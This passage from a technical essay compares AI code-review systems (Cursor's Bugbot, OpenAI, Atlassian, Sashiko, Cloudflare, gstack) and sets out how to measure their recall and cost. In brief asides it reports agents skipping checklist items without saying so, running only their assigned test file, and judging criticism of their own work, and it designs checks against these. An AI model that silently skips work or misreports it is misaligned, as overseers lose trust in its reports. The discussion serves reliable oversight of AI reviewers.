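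Cursor, which makes a code editor, moved its reviewer Bugbot away from repeated passes. The version launched in July 2025 read each diff eight times in parallel, in a different order each time (Kaplan, 2026, *Building a better Bugbot*). Bugbot then grouped similar findings, dropped those that came from only one pass and had another model check the rest.

Kaplan calls this majority voting, but dropping only single reports is much less strict than requiring a majority. Suppose each pass has an independent 20% chance of finding a defect:

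| Rule for eight passes | Chance that the defect survives |
|---|---|
| Any pass reports it | 83% |
| At least two passes report it | 50% |
| At least five passes report it | 1% |

In autumn 2025, Cursor replaced the eight fixed passes with an agent that chooses what to investigate. Kaplan reports that this brought the largest gains but gives no separate figures for it. The agent was too cautious at first, so Cursor told it to pursue every suspicious pattern. Over 11 versions, the share of reported bugs that developers fixed before merging rose from 52% to over 70%, and the number reported per review rose from 0.4 to 0.7. Cursor ran 40 major experiments in that time, and its tests also covered models, prompts and filters, so the overall improvement doesn't show how much the agent alone contributed.

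*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) compared GPT-5 given only the diff with GPT-5 given access to the repository and the ability to run code. People graded the model's comments on recent commits from popular open-source projects. With the extra access, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms. This is better evidence about repository access than *SWE-PRBench* provides, because the reviewer could choose what to open, but the test can't separate the benefit of reading more code from the benefit of running it.

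*Code Reviewer already knew the rules. We gave it history* describes an attempt by Atlassian, which makes the task and bug tracker Jira, to give its AI code reviewer a team's past decisions. For each pull request, the reviewer looked for a similar past issue in the same repository and read the diff and review comments from that work.

Atlassian tried this on customers' pull requests in March 2026, using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers acted on 41.9% of the comments when the reviewer had both kinds of history, compared with 31.9% in the control group. The reviewer also posted slightly fewer comments per run (2.11 against 2.28). That works out to 0.88 comments per run that developers acted on, compared with 0.73 in the control group.

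The two groups may not be comparable, however. The control group contained 7,777 of the 15,616 runs, almost exactly half, while only 875 runs had both kinds of history. Judging by these sizes, Atlassian seems to have split the runs evenly and then kept only the runs in the test half for which it had found a similar past issue. If so, the control group included many pull requests with no such match. Teams that keep good records in Jira might act on more comments anyway.

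Atlassian's earlier offline test did measure recall, against human-reviewed comments. Across 220 cases, adding both kinds of history raised recall from 7.3% to 9.8%, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). History from other repositories brought no significant gain, and in two cases that Atlassian examined, it either had no effect or made the review worse.

### What an accepted comment measures

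OpenAI, Cursor and Atlassian all track how often developers change the code after a review comment. This rate roughly measures precision but can't measure recall, because a missed defect produces no comment.

Suppose a set of changes contains 100 real defects. One reviewer files 10 reports, and developers fix 8 of them. Another files 100 reports, and developers fix 50. If every fix removes a different real defect, the first reviewer has an acceptance rate of 80% and a recall of 8%, while the second has 50% for both. A company that chose by acceptance rate would pick the first reviewer, even though it misses 92 defects and the second misses 50.

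Comment counts have a similar problem. The share of Anthropic's pull requests with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, which could mean that the reviewer was finding many more of the defects or that it had a lower threshold for commenting. Counting the defects that developers fix before merging removes some of the noise, but calculating the share of defects found still requires knowing how many there were in total.

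Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of precision. In *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, Zhao counts every finding that developers left unresolved as a false positive. But a developer may postpone fixing a real bug, or let an agent "fix" code that was already right. Zhao reports that developers resolved 78% of Bugbot's findings on public repositories and 45% of those from OpenAI's Codex. In Augment's benchmark, though, Codex had higher precision than Bugbot. The products review different repositories for different customers, so the gap in Zhao's figures may partly reflect who uses each product.

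Atlassian's own results also differ widely by measure. Its reviewer had a precision of about 6% in the offline control group, yet developers acted on 32% of its comments in the live control group. In the offline test, a comment counts as correct only if it matches a reference comment, while a developer can act on any comment that seems worthwhile.

Developers changed the code after 46% of comments from OpenAI's reviewer on pull requests written entirely by Codex, and after 53% of its comments on pull requests written by people. Trębacz and colleagues use comparisons of this kind to check whether the reviewer still works on code written by the same underlying model it uses, and conclude that it remains similarly effective. But if the reviewer overlooks the mistakes that Codex tends to make, those mistakes produce no comments, so the rate would not reveal them.

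There are sensible reasons to care about precision anyway. OpenAI deliberately accepted somewhat lower recall, because developers stop using a noisy tool. Trębacz and colleagues want each finding to have a high expected value, which they write as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

For example, suppose checking a report costs $10 and a false alarm costs another $20 in wasted work. If the suspected defect would cost $500, the report is worth making when it has more than about a 6% chance of being right. If the defect would cost only $20, the chance must exceed 75%. A single confidence threshold for all findings would therefore discard some doubtful reports that were worth checking because the defect would be serious.

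### Bugs that got past review

Defects found after merging give part of the total needed to calculate a review's recall. Suppose a team fixes 80 real defects before merging because of review, then finds 20 more in the same changes after they cause production failures. The review's recall is at most 80%, and finding more defects would lower that figure. The team can also run a new reviewer on the old changes to see which of the 20 it reports.

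The largest test of this kind comes from Sashiko, an open-source system for reviewing patches (proposed changes) to the Linux kernel. Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, reports testing it on 1,000 recent bugs, collected using the "Fixes:" lines that kernel developers can add to a repair to name the commit where the bug began. Gushchin did not filter out the hard bugs. Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53% of the 1,000 bugs, up from the low 30s a couple of months earlier.

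The documentation for the Linux Foundation's *sashiko 0.2.5* gives the figure as 53.6% and describes eleven stages. Seven examine different aspects of the patch, including its purpose, the order in which the code runs, memory, locking (which stops parallel tasks from interfering with each other) and security. The other four merge duplicates, resolve conflicts, verify the remaining concerns and write the report. Gushchin's message *Re: Stop false review statements* (2026) reports an average of 3.5 million tokens per patch. He says separate passes improve the result because a model tends to stop checking locking once it has found a memory leak. He adds that repeating the same pass and combining the findings also helps.

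A recall of 53% on bugs that people missed is impressive, and the unfiltered sample makes it more credible. But the documentation goes too far in suggesting that Sashiko is "in some sense" above the human level because people missed all of these bugs. The sample includes only bugs that passed human review, so human reviewers score zero on it however skilled they are. They had caught other bugs before merging, and nobody tested how many of those Sashiko would find. The sample also leaves out bugs that nobody has discovered yet. If the developers tuned the prompts on the same 1,000 bugs, performance on new ones could be lower.

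False alarms are harder to count, and the documentation's estimate of "well within 20% range" is based on limited manual checks. Some kernel maintainers find the tool much noisier than that. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026) describes a dispute in which Andrew Morton, who wanted to make Sashiko mandatory for memory management patches, cited a hit rate of about 60%. Lorenzo Stoakes objected that this was the rate per review, not per comment. If every review had three comments, each independently right 26% of the time, about 60% of reviews would contain at least one correct comment, but 74% of the comments would be wrong.

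Two companies have tested reviewers on changes that led to production incidents. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) reports that Datadog, a monitoring company, reconstructed pull requests that had contributed to past incidents and had Codex review them. Engineers who had owned the incidents judged that the feedback would have made a difference in more than 10 cases, about 22% of those examined. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

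| Replay of past changes | Cases | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Sashiko on the Linux kernel | 1,000 bugs | 53–54% |
| Codex at Datadog | About 50 incidents, judging from the percentage | About 22% |
| Claude at Anthropic | Not stated | Roughly a third |

These percentages can't be used to rank the reviewers, because the codebases and the standards for success differ. Datadog's standard is stricter in one respect, since feedback counted only if it was useful enough to change what happened. But the engineers already knew how each incident ended, which makes a vague warning look more useful than it would have at the time. A fair replay would also include harmless changes and count the false alarms the reviewer raises on them.

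Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI report that fewer pull requests now need bug fixes after merging. They give no numbers, and the improvement could have come from better coding models rather than from the AI reviewer.

### What the designs have in common

The systems share some features, but they use them in different ways:

| System | Scope of one review | Models | Passes | Outcome measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
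| Cloudflare | Merge request, with repository access | Mid-tier specialists, top-tier coordinator | Up to seven, then a judge | Overrides on 0.6% of merge requests |
| Anthropic Code Review | Pull request and adjacent code | Not stated | Several in parallel, then verification | Under 1% of findings marked incorrect |
| OpenAI reviewer | Pull request, with repository access and code execution | Codex models trained for review | Not stated | 52.7% of comments led to a code change |
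| Bugbot, July 2025 | Pull request | Not stated | Eight, then a validator | 52% of reported bugs fixed |
| Bugbot, January 2026 | Pull request, with an agent choosing where to look | Not stated | One agent | Over 70% of reported bugs fixed |
| Atlassian | Pull request and a similar past change | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not stated | 41.9% of comments acted on |
| Sashiko | Patch, with the kernel's code and history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Seven, then four stages to check and report | 53.6% of escaped bugs found |

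Cloudflare, Anthropic, Sashiko and the original Bugbot all separate finding defects from checking the findings. Of the four, only Cloudflare reports using a stronger model to judge what cheaper ones found. Sashiko used Gemini 3.1 Pro throughout its test. The designs are good support for having a separate check, but weaker support for using the most expensive model to do it.

Cloudflare and Anthropic also vary the depth of review, mainly by the size of the change. Size is an imperfect guide to risk. Anthropic describes a case where its reviewer flagged a one-line change to a production service as critical, and the change would have broken login. Under Cloudflare's rules, a change of that size would get only the trivial review unless the file's path looked security-related.

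Anthropic's and Cloudflare's reviewers also treat old code differently. On the storage project TrueNAS, Anthropic's reviewer found a bug that kept wiping stored encryption keys, although the bug was in existing code next to the change. Cloudflare's security reviewer would have to ignore such a bug if the merge request didn't affect it. That may be reasonable when the aim is to approve one change quickly, but finding the bug then requires a separate scan.

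None of these reports describes a test that removed a top-tier review step and counted the defects that then escaped. They also don't compare per-change reviews with a final review of the same branch. If a pull request contains a whole branch, Cloudflare's mid-tier specialists are already doing a form of whole-branch review. OpenAI has something like two layers, because many of its engineers run the reviewer before pushing code and it runs again on the pull request, but OpenAI doesn't report what either run adds.

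Cursor comes closest to replacing an expensive model. It credits its own model, Composer 2.5, for several improvements announced in *Bugbot is now over 3x faster, 22% cheaper* (Smale, Volkov and Zhao, 2026). The average number of bugs reported per review rose from 0.56 to 0.62, and the average review time fell from about five minutes to 90 seconds. Composer 2.5 placed behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on several independent coding benchmarks, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

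A reviewer can therefore become cheaper without reporting fewer bugs, even when its model isn't the strongest available. But the starting figure of 0.56 is lower than the 0.7 that Kaplan gave in January, so Cursor may have changed what it counts. The new model may also report more bugs but miss serious ones that the old model found. Cursor could check this by running both versions of the reviewer on changes whose bugs were found only after merging.

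## How to design the layers and test whether one can be dropped

Without a direct test of dropping the top-tier review, any design for the layers has to rely on partial evidence and judgement. The design below is for a team whose agents write most of its code.

| Layer | What it reads | Model | Defects it is there for | Can it block a merge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and static analysis | The whole repository, after every change | None | Broken behaviour, familiar flaws, omissions that a rule can describe | Yes, if a test fails |
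| Per-change review | Brief, diff and repository | Mid-tier, or cheap at high effort | Local defects, and contextual ones that leave a clue in the diff | Yes, on a confirmed serious finding |
| Review of where changes meet | Code and data that two or more tasks share, and the project's rules | Top-tier | Cross-change defects and omissions | Yes, on a confirmed serious finding |
| Whole-branch review | Specification, full diff, open findings and repository | Top-tier, or mid-tier at low risk | Whatever the earlier layers missed | Yes, on a confirmed serious finding |
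| Human decision | Specification, open findings, and a list of what nobody checked | None | Wrong requirements, and risks that only the team can accept | Yes |

### Tests and static analysis

The first layer should be static analysis and the tests, because both are cheap to repeat. Static analysis uses a program to look for suspicious patterns in code without running it. The evidence for this layer is fairly good. In the railway signalling study, reading the code once and testing it once was estimated to leave fewer faults than doing either twice. The team should run its whole test suite after every change, since Vincent's agents tended to run only the test file named in their task.

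A failing test should block the merge, but a static analysis warning is often a false alarm and needs checking first. In OpenAI's guide to building a security reviewer, a specialist model reviews each warning and an independent validator proposes a decision. An ordinary program then stops the review if the models skipped a warning or reviewed one more than once. Any layer that works through a list could use the same check, because a model can skip an item without reporting it.

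### Reviewing each change

A per-change reviewer needs the brief, the diff and permission to open other files. Yang and colleagues' comparison gives about equal support to using a cheaper model at high reasoning effort and using a mid-tier model, so each team should test its choice on its own code.

A script should stop the review from starting if an input is missing, because the Superpowers reviewers that had no brief didn't notice. The reviewer should also be able to answer "not checked" instead of pass or fail, and should then list what it would have needed.

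Some review questions should require the reviewer to read code outside the diff. gstack, a set of instructions for coding agents by Garry Tan, has one for changes that add a new status or type. If a task adds the invoice status "disputed", the reviewer searches for every file that handles "paid" or "overdue" and checks whether it also handles "disputed". The reviewer also needs code outside the diff to catch the invoice total that adds tax twice and the `require_manager` check that accepts the manager of any board, although gstack describes new statuses and types as the only category in which the diff isn't enough. It would help to ask what each called function does.

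Some changes may not need a review of their own. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026) describes how Meta handles codemods, which are scripts that make similar edits across many files. If a codemod follows fixed rules, Meta reviews the script once and lets its individual changes skip AI review. Every change gets an AI review when a language model generates the edits, because the output can vary.

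### Where changes meet

Before coding starts, Superpowers compares every pair of tasks that share a file or an interface. A team can repeat the comparison on the code the agents wrote. A program can list the files that two tasks both changed, the functions that one task changed and another uses, and the data that one task writes and another reads. Ten tasks make 45 pairs, most of which will probably share nothing. For each pair that does, the reviewer reads both pieces of code and checks whether either depends on something the other changed.

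This would put the cached invoice page on the list, because task 2 stores a page and task 5 changes what the page contains. It might not catch the WebSocket that accepts players without a login, because the flaw is a missing connection between the login code and the WebSocket code, which may have no file, function or data in common.

To catch omissions like that, the team needs a list of rules that must hold everywhere and a list of every entry point. For the invoicing program, the check might look like this:

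| Entry point | Login | Owner only | Rate limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show invoice | Present | Present | Present |
| Invoice PDF | Present | Missing | Present |
| Live updates over a WebSocket | Missing | Missing | Missing |
| Login form | Not needed | Not needed | Missing |

A program should build the first column from the application itself, because an agent that forgot about a route may also leave it off a handwritten list. Many of the cells can then become tests. For example, a test can log in as customer A, request customer B's PDF and check that the request is refused. The team can also make the build fail whenever a new entry point has no row. These tests cover old routes that don't appear in the branch's diff, and they cost almost nothing to repeat.

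Nobody has measured how well a review of the meeting points works. Using a top-tier model for it is a judgement based on the small amount of code involved and on CodeRabbit's report that Astra's advantage was larger in harder, multi-file reviews.

### The whole branch and the human decision

A strong model given a wide scope and a vague request may find few problems. Paina and colleagues also tried replacing their 740 separate audit passes with a single session and a basic prompt. That session reported fewer than 100 findings across 20 repositories and caught under 1% of the known bugs, although its precision was high. A branch is usually much smaller than a repository, but a model told only to "review this branch" could still stop early and report little. It seems safer to give the reviewer the specification, the list of tasks and the open findings, and to require an answer on each item.

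The reviewer should also state what it didn't read. One of gstack's reviewers sees only a summary of the changed test files and has to mention this in its report. gstack continues when a reviewer times out or can't log in, which is reasonable for an optional pass. If the team relies on a pass, a timeout should block the merge, because it could otherwise be mistaken for a clean result.

Keeping a human reviewer as the last layer is also a judgement call. Willison (2026) quotes members of the Claude Code team, who regard "did a human read the code?" as an imprecise substitute for asking what could go wrong and which check should catch it. By that standard, people should concentrate on what can't be learned from the code, such as how much traffic the server must handle.

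Whoever approves the merge should also read the decisions the agents made on their own, because the reviewers may have assumed they were right. The copy of the Superpowers instructions on Smithery tells the controller to settle most conflicts without asking, and to record each decision, the reason for it and the consequences if it is wrong. The controller stops to ask a person only before a destructive operation, a security-sensitive action or an outside effect such as a merge, or if the plan is so broken that it could only guess.

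### Choosing depth by risk

gstack has tried choosing the depth of review by diff size. In March 2026, Tan introduced this rule for adversarial reviews, in which a model tries to find ways to make the code fail:

| Changed lines | Adversarial review |
|---|---|
| Under 50 | None |
| 50 to 199 | One by a model from another maker |
| 200 or more | All four review passes |

By the end of the month he had dropped it. According to gstack's *Changelog* (2026), "diff size was never a good proxy for risk", and Claude and Codex now review a five-line change to login code as closely as a 500-line feature. Only a formal pass-or-fail review still requires a diff of at least 200 lines. Trail of Bits' *Differential Security Review*, a set of review instructions from a security company, cites Heartbleed to make the same argument. Heartbleed was a notorious flaw in encryption software that it counts as two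 lines.

Tan explains the change but doesn't say how many defects either rule missed. Reviewing every change in depth also costs more. A team that pays by the token has to pay for gstack's Claude pass, although gstack describes it as free.

A team that can't afford this could decide based on what a change might affect. Trail of Bits concentrates on login and permissions, cryptography, transfers of value and calls to outside services. Deleting data and changing a function that many files use seem like sensible additions. Cloudflare's risk sorting relies partly on file paths, which won't flag an ordinary-looking file that has just become sensitive. Tan's *Red Team Review* helps with this by running an extra pass if the diff is over 200 lines or if the security reviewer has already found something critical, so a small change can still get the extra pass.

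### From a finding to a repair

Someone should confirm a finding before an agent acts on it, ideally by writing a test that fails because of the defect. Yadav's *Multi-Agent Adversarial Code Review* reports 112 findings from nine pull requests. The agent developing the code confirmed 101, rejected 8 and left 3 as ambiguous. These are one developer's own figures, and an agent judging criticism of its own work is unlikely to be neutral, so they don't establish 90% precision. But the check did prevent possibly unnecessary edits for eight findings.

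By the expected-value formula from Trębacz and colleagues, a low-confidence report of a serious flaw can still be worth checking. gstack, however, omits findings with confidence scores of 3 or 4 out of 10 from its main report.

After the repair, the new test and the rest of the suite should pass, and a reviewer should read the repair's diff. Smithery's copy of the Superpowers instructions requires this review even for small fixes, because "unreviewed fixes are how regressions land". Fixers sometimes broke working code in Imbue's experiments, which supports the rule. Vincent uses a cheap or mid-tier model for this review. That choice is a judgement call, but the reviewer has only a few findings and a short diff to consider.

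### Between keeping the top-tier pass and dropping it

A team can also spend less on the expensive pass without removing it. In the costs below, the whole-branch review is the same hypothetical one as before, the review of where changes meet uses 30,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens, and one branch in four counts as risky.

| Option | Average cost per branch | What the team gives up |
|---|---|---|
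| Top-tier review of every branch | $1.20 | Nothing |
| Mid-tier review of every branch | $0.30 | Defects that only the stronger model recognises |
| Top-tier review of where changes meet | $0.36 | Other defects that per-change review missed, and connections missing from the list |
| Top-tier review of risky branches only | $0.30 | Defects that only this review would catch on the other branches |

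The three cheaper options cost about the same here, so the choice depends on what each would miss. How much worse a mid-tier model does varies by maker and task. The gap was large between Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Yang and colleagues' benchmark, but small overall between Astra and Sol in CodeRabbit's test. Reviewing only the places where changes meet can miss problems at any place left off the list, and reviewing only risky branches can miss problems in a branch whose risk wasn't recognised in advance.

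A reasonable default is a mid-tier review of ordinary branches and a top-tier review of risky ones. This keeps the wide scope for every branch and would cost about $0.53 per branch on these figures. That is only 67 cents less than using the top tier every time, so a team with similar prices has little reason to economise. At the $15 to $25 that Anthropic quotes for its review service, it is worth calculating properly whether to economise.

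### When a pass pays for itself

A review pass is worth its price if

price of the pass < extra serious defects it catches per branch × loss that catching each one avoids

If a review pass costs $25 per branch and catches one extra serious defect in every 50 branches, it breaks even when each missed defect would cost $1,250 (50 × $25). If the pass costs $1.20 per branch and catches the same number, it breaks even at $60 per defect.

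"Extra" means that no other layer would have caught the defect before release. The price should include the time people spend on the results. If the $25 pass also raises two false alarms per branch and each takes $10 of someone's time, the total price is $45 and the break-even loss is $2,250.

The rule can also compare two versions of a pass. Suppose a mid-tier version costs $6.25 and catches 0.015 extra defects per branch, so it breaks even at about $417 per defect. Moving up to the top tier costs another $18.75 and catches another 0.005 defects, so the upgrade pays only if each defect would cost at least $3,750. The top-tier pass can therefore be worth more than its price and still be a worse choice than the mid-tier one.

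Average results can hide rare, very costly defects. If only top-tier review would catch a $1 million defect that occurs once in 10,000 branches, catching it is worth $100 per branch. No practical test would measure a rate that low, so whether to pay for top-tier review of payment or login code will remain partly a judgement.

### A test with planted defects

The number of extra defects is the hard part of the calculation, but a team can estimate it by planting defects in finished branches. It could take 30 branches, with their commits and task briefs, and make two altered versions of each. Each version would contain two planted defects, such as a local and a cross-change defect in one and a contextual defect and an omission in the other. That gives 60 altered branches with 30 defects of each kind. The team can use the 30 originals to measure how often reviewers raise false alarms, though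 the originals may also contain real bugs.

Planting more defects in each branch would save money but could distort the results. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B found 91% of the flaws when each C file contained one, 55% when each contained three and 39% when each contained nine. That model is old, but in *SWR-Bench*, Gemini's recall also fell as pull requests contained more issues.

The team must put the defects in the commit history as well as in the final code. For a cross-change defect, the team puts half of the defect in one task and half in another, and checks that each half looks correct alone. The per-change reviewers see each commit as it stood at the time, and the whole-branch reviewer sees the finished branch, with no repairs made between the two stages of review. The team should also remove later commits from the test copy, or an agent could find the fix in the project's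 history.

Planted defects may be much easier to find than natural ones, an argument that Briand, El Emam and colleagues (1997) attribute to Musa and others in *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections*. A team can make the test more realistic by using bugs it once shipped.

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) takes this approach with 40 pull requests that introduced real vulnerabilities. The organisation had learned of them through bug bounties, hired attackers and its own engineers. With only 40 cases, a few results can change the detection rate by several percentage points, and each source tends to reveal certain kinds of flaw. Such records may contain few cross-change defects, in which case the team would have to plant some.

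The team then runs both arrangements, the cheap layers with and without the top-tier pass, three times on each of the 90 branches. The reviewers use their everyday prompts, which don't mention the planted defects. A third arrangement, in which a mid-tier model reviews the whole branch, would help to show how much of any benefit comes from reviewing the whole branch and how much from using a stronger model. The 270 top-tier reviews cost $324 at the invented prices and would cost $6,750 at $25 each.

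Whoever grades the reports shouldn't know which arrangement produced them. A defect counts as found only if the report explains it well enough for a developer to fix it. If a model grades the reports, a person should check a sample of its grades, because the results can be no more accurate than the grading.

The results need a separate row for each kind of defect. In this invented example, the counts are averages over the three runs, and the team has estimated from its records how often each kind of serious defect occurs:

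| Kind | Planted | Found by the cheap layers | Added by the top-tier pass | Serious defects per 100 branches | Extra catches per 100 branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 30 | 24 | 2 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Contextual | 30 | 13 | 6 | 3 | 0.6 |
| Cross-change | 30 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Omission | 30 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 0.2 |

Of the 30 local defects, the top-tier pass catches 2 that the other passes miss. Local defects occur in about 6 of every 100 branches, so the pass would catch 6 × 2/30 = 0.4 extra local defects per 100 branches. The four rows add up to 2.0 extra defects per 100 branches, which is the 0.02 per branch in the cost rule. Cross-change defects are a sixth of the team's serious defects but account for 40% of the extra defects the pass catches.

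This measures only detection. Repairs can introduce new defects, so before dropping the pass, the team should also run the complete workflow with and without it on a few new plans.

### What zero misses can prove

Even if the cheap layers find all 30 cross-change defects in a test, their true miss rate could still be as high as about 10%. If they miss a share m of such defects, the chance of seeing no misses among n independent defects is (1 − m)^n. That chance is 5% when m ≈ 3/n (the rule of three), which is 10% for n = 30.

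Running the same 30 defects three times doesn't make n equal to 90, because a defect that is easy to catch in one run is probably easy in the others. Thirty near-copies of one mistake don't count as 30 defects either. Pooling all four kinds of defect would give n = 120 and a limit of 2.5%, but that limit would apply to the mixture, not to cross-change defects alone.

The rule also applies to ordinary work. If the top-tier pass adds no serious findings on 30 real branches, its long-run rate could still be as high as 0.1 per branch. At that rate, a $25 pass pays for itself if each missed defect would cost at least $250. It takes about 150 branches without an extra finding to show that the rate is probably below 0.02, so a month without one is weak evidence for dropping the pass.

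### Estimating the defects nobody found

A team can estimate how many real defects remain from the overlap between two reviewers. Biologists count animals this way. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. If the reviewers find n₁ and n₂ defects and have m in common, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose one reviewer finds 20 real defects, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together the reviewers found 25 different defects, so about 5 remain.

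The formula assumes that every defect is equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. The earlier example of 60 local defects shows how far off the estimate can be when some defects are harder to find. Each cheap pass finds 90% of the easier half and 10% of the harder half. Two passes find 30 defects each, with 24.6 in common on average, so the formula gives 30 × 30 / 24.6, or about 37. The passes have found about 35 different defects between them, so the team would conclude that one or two are left, when there are about 25.

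Reviewers with different strengths cause the opposite error. If one reviewer finds easy the half of the defects that the other finds hard, their findings share only 5.4 defects and the formula gives 167. The overlap between a security specialist's findings and a performance specialist's is therefore weak evidence of how many defects remain.

Briand and colleagues tested several versions of this method, capture–recapture, on data from the NASA experiments with perspective-based reading, where they knew the defects in each document. The median estimates were consistently too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough to use. With four or five, they recommend a version that allows some defects to be harder to find than others, and versions of that type had a median error of 5% to 16%. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* found that most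 evaluations recommend the same version.

In its simplest form, that method adds to the number of different defects found (D) a share of those that only one of the k reviewers found (f₁):

N = D + f₁ × (k − 1) / k

Four cheap passes together would find about 40 of the 60 local defects, including about 9 that only one pass would find. The estimated total would then be 40 + 9 × 3/4, or about 47, which is better than 37 but still well short of 60.

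In *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam tried to correct the underestimate using experience from earlier inspections. A team could do something similar by comparing the estimate with the number of defects it planted.

The bias is probably worse with AI reviewers than it was with NASA's inspectors, because of the correlated errors that Kim and colleagues measured. Stronger models make more similar mistakes, and difficulty alone doesn't seem to explain this, since Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. If similar models review the code, a high estimate of remaining defects is a good reason to look again, but a low one doesn't show that the branch is nearly clean. Four diff-only reviewers could all find the same local defects and produce an estimate of zero remaining while missing every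 cross-change defect.
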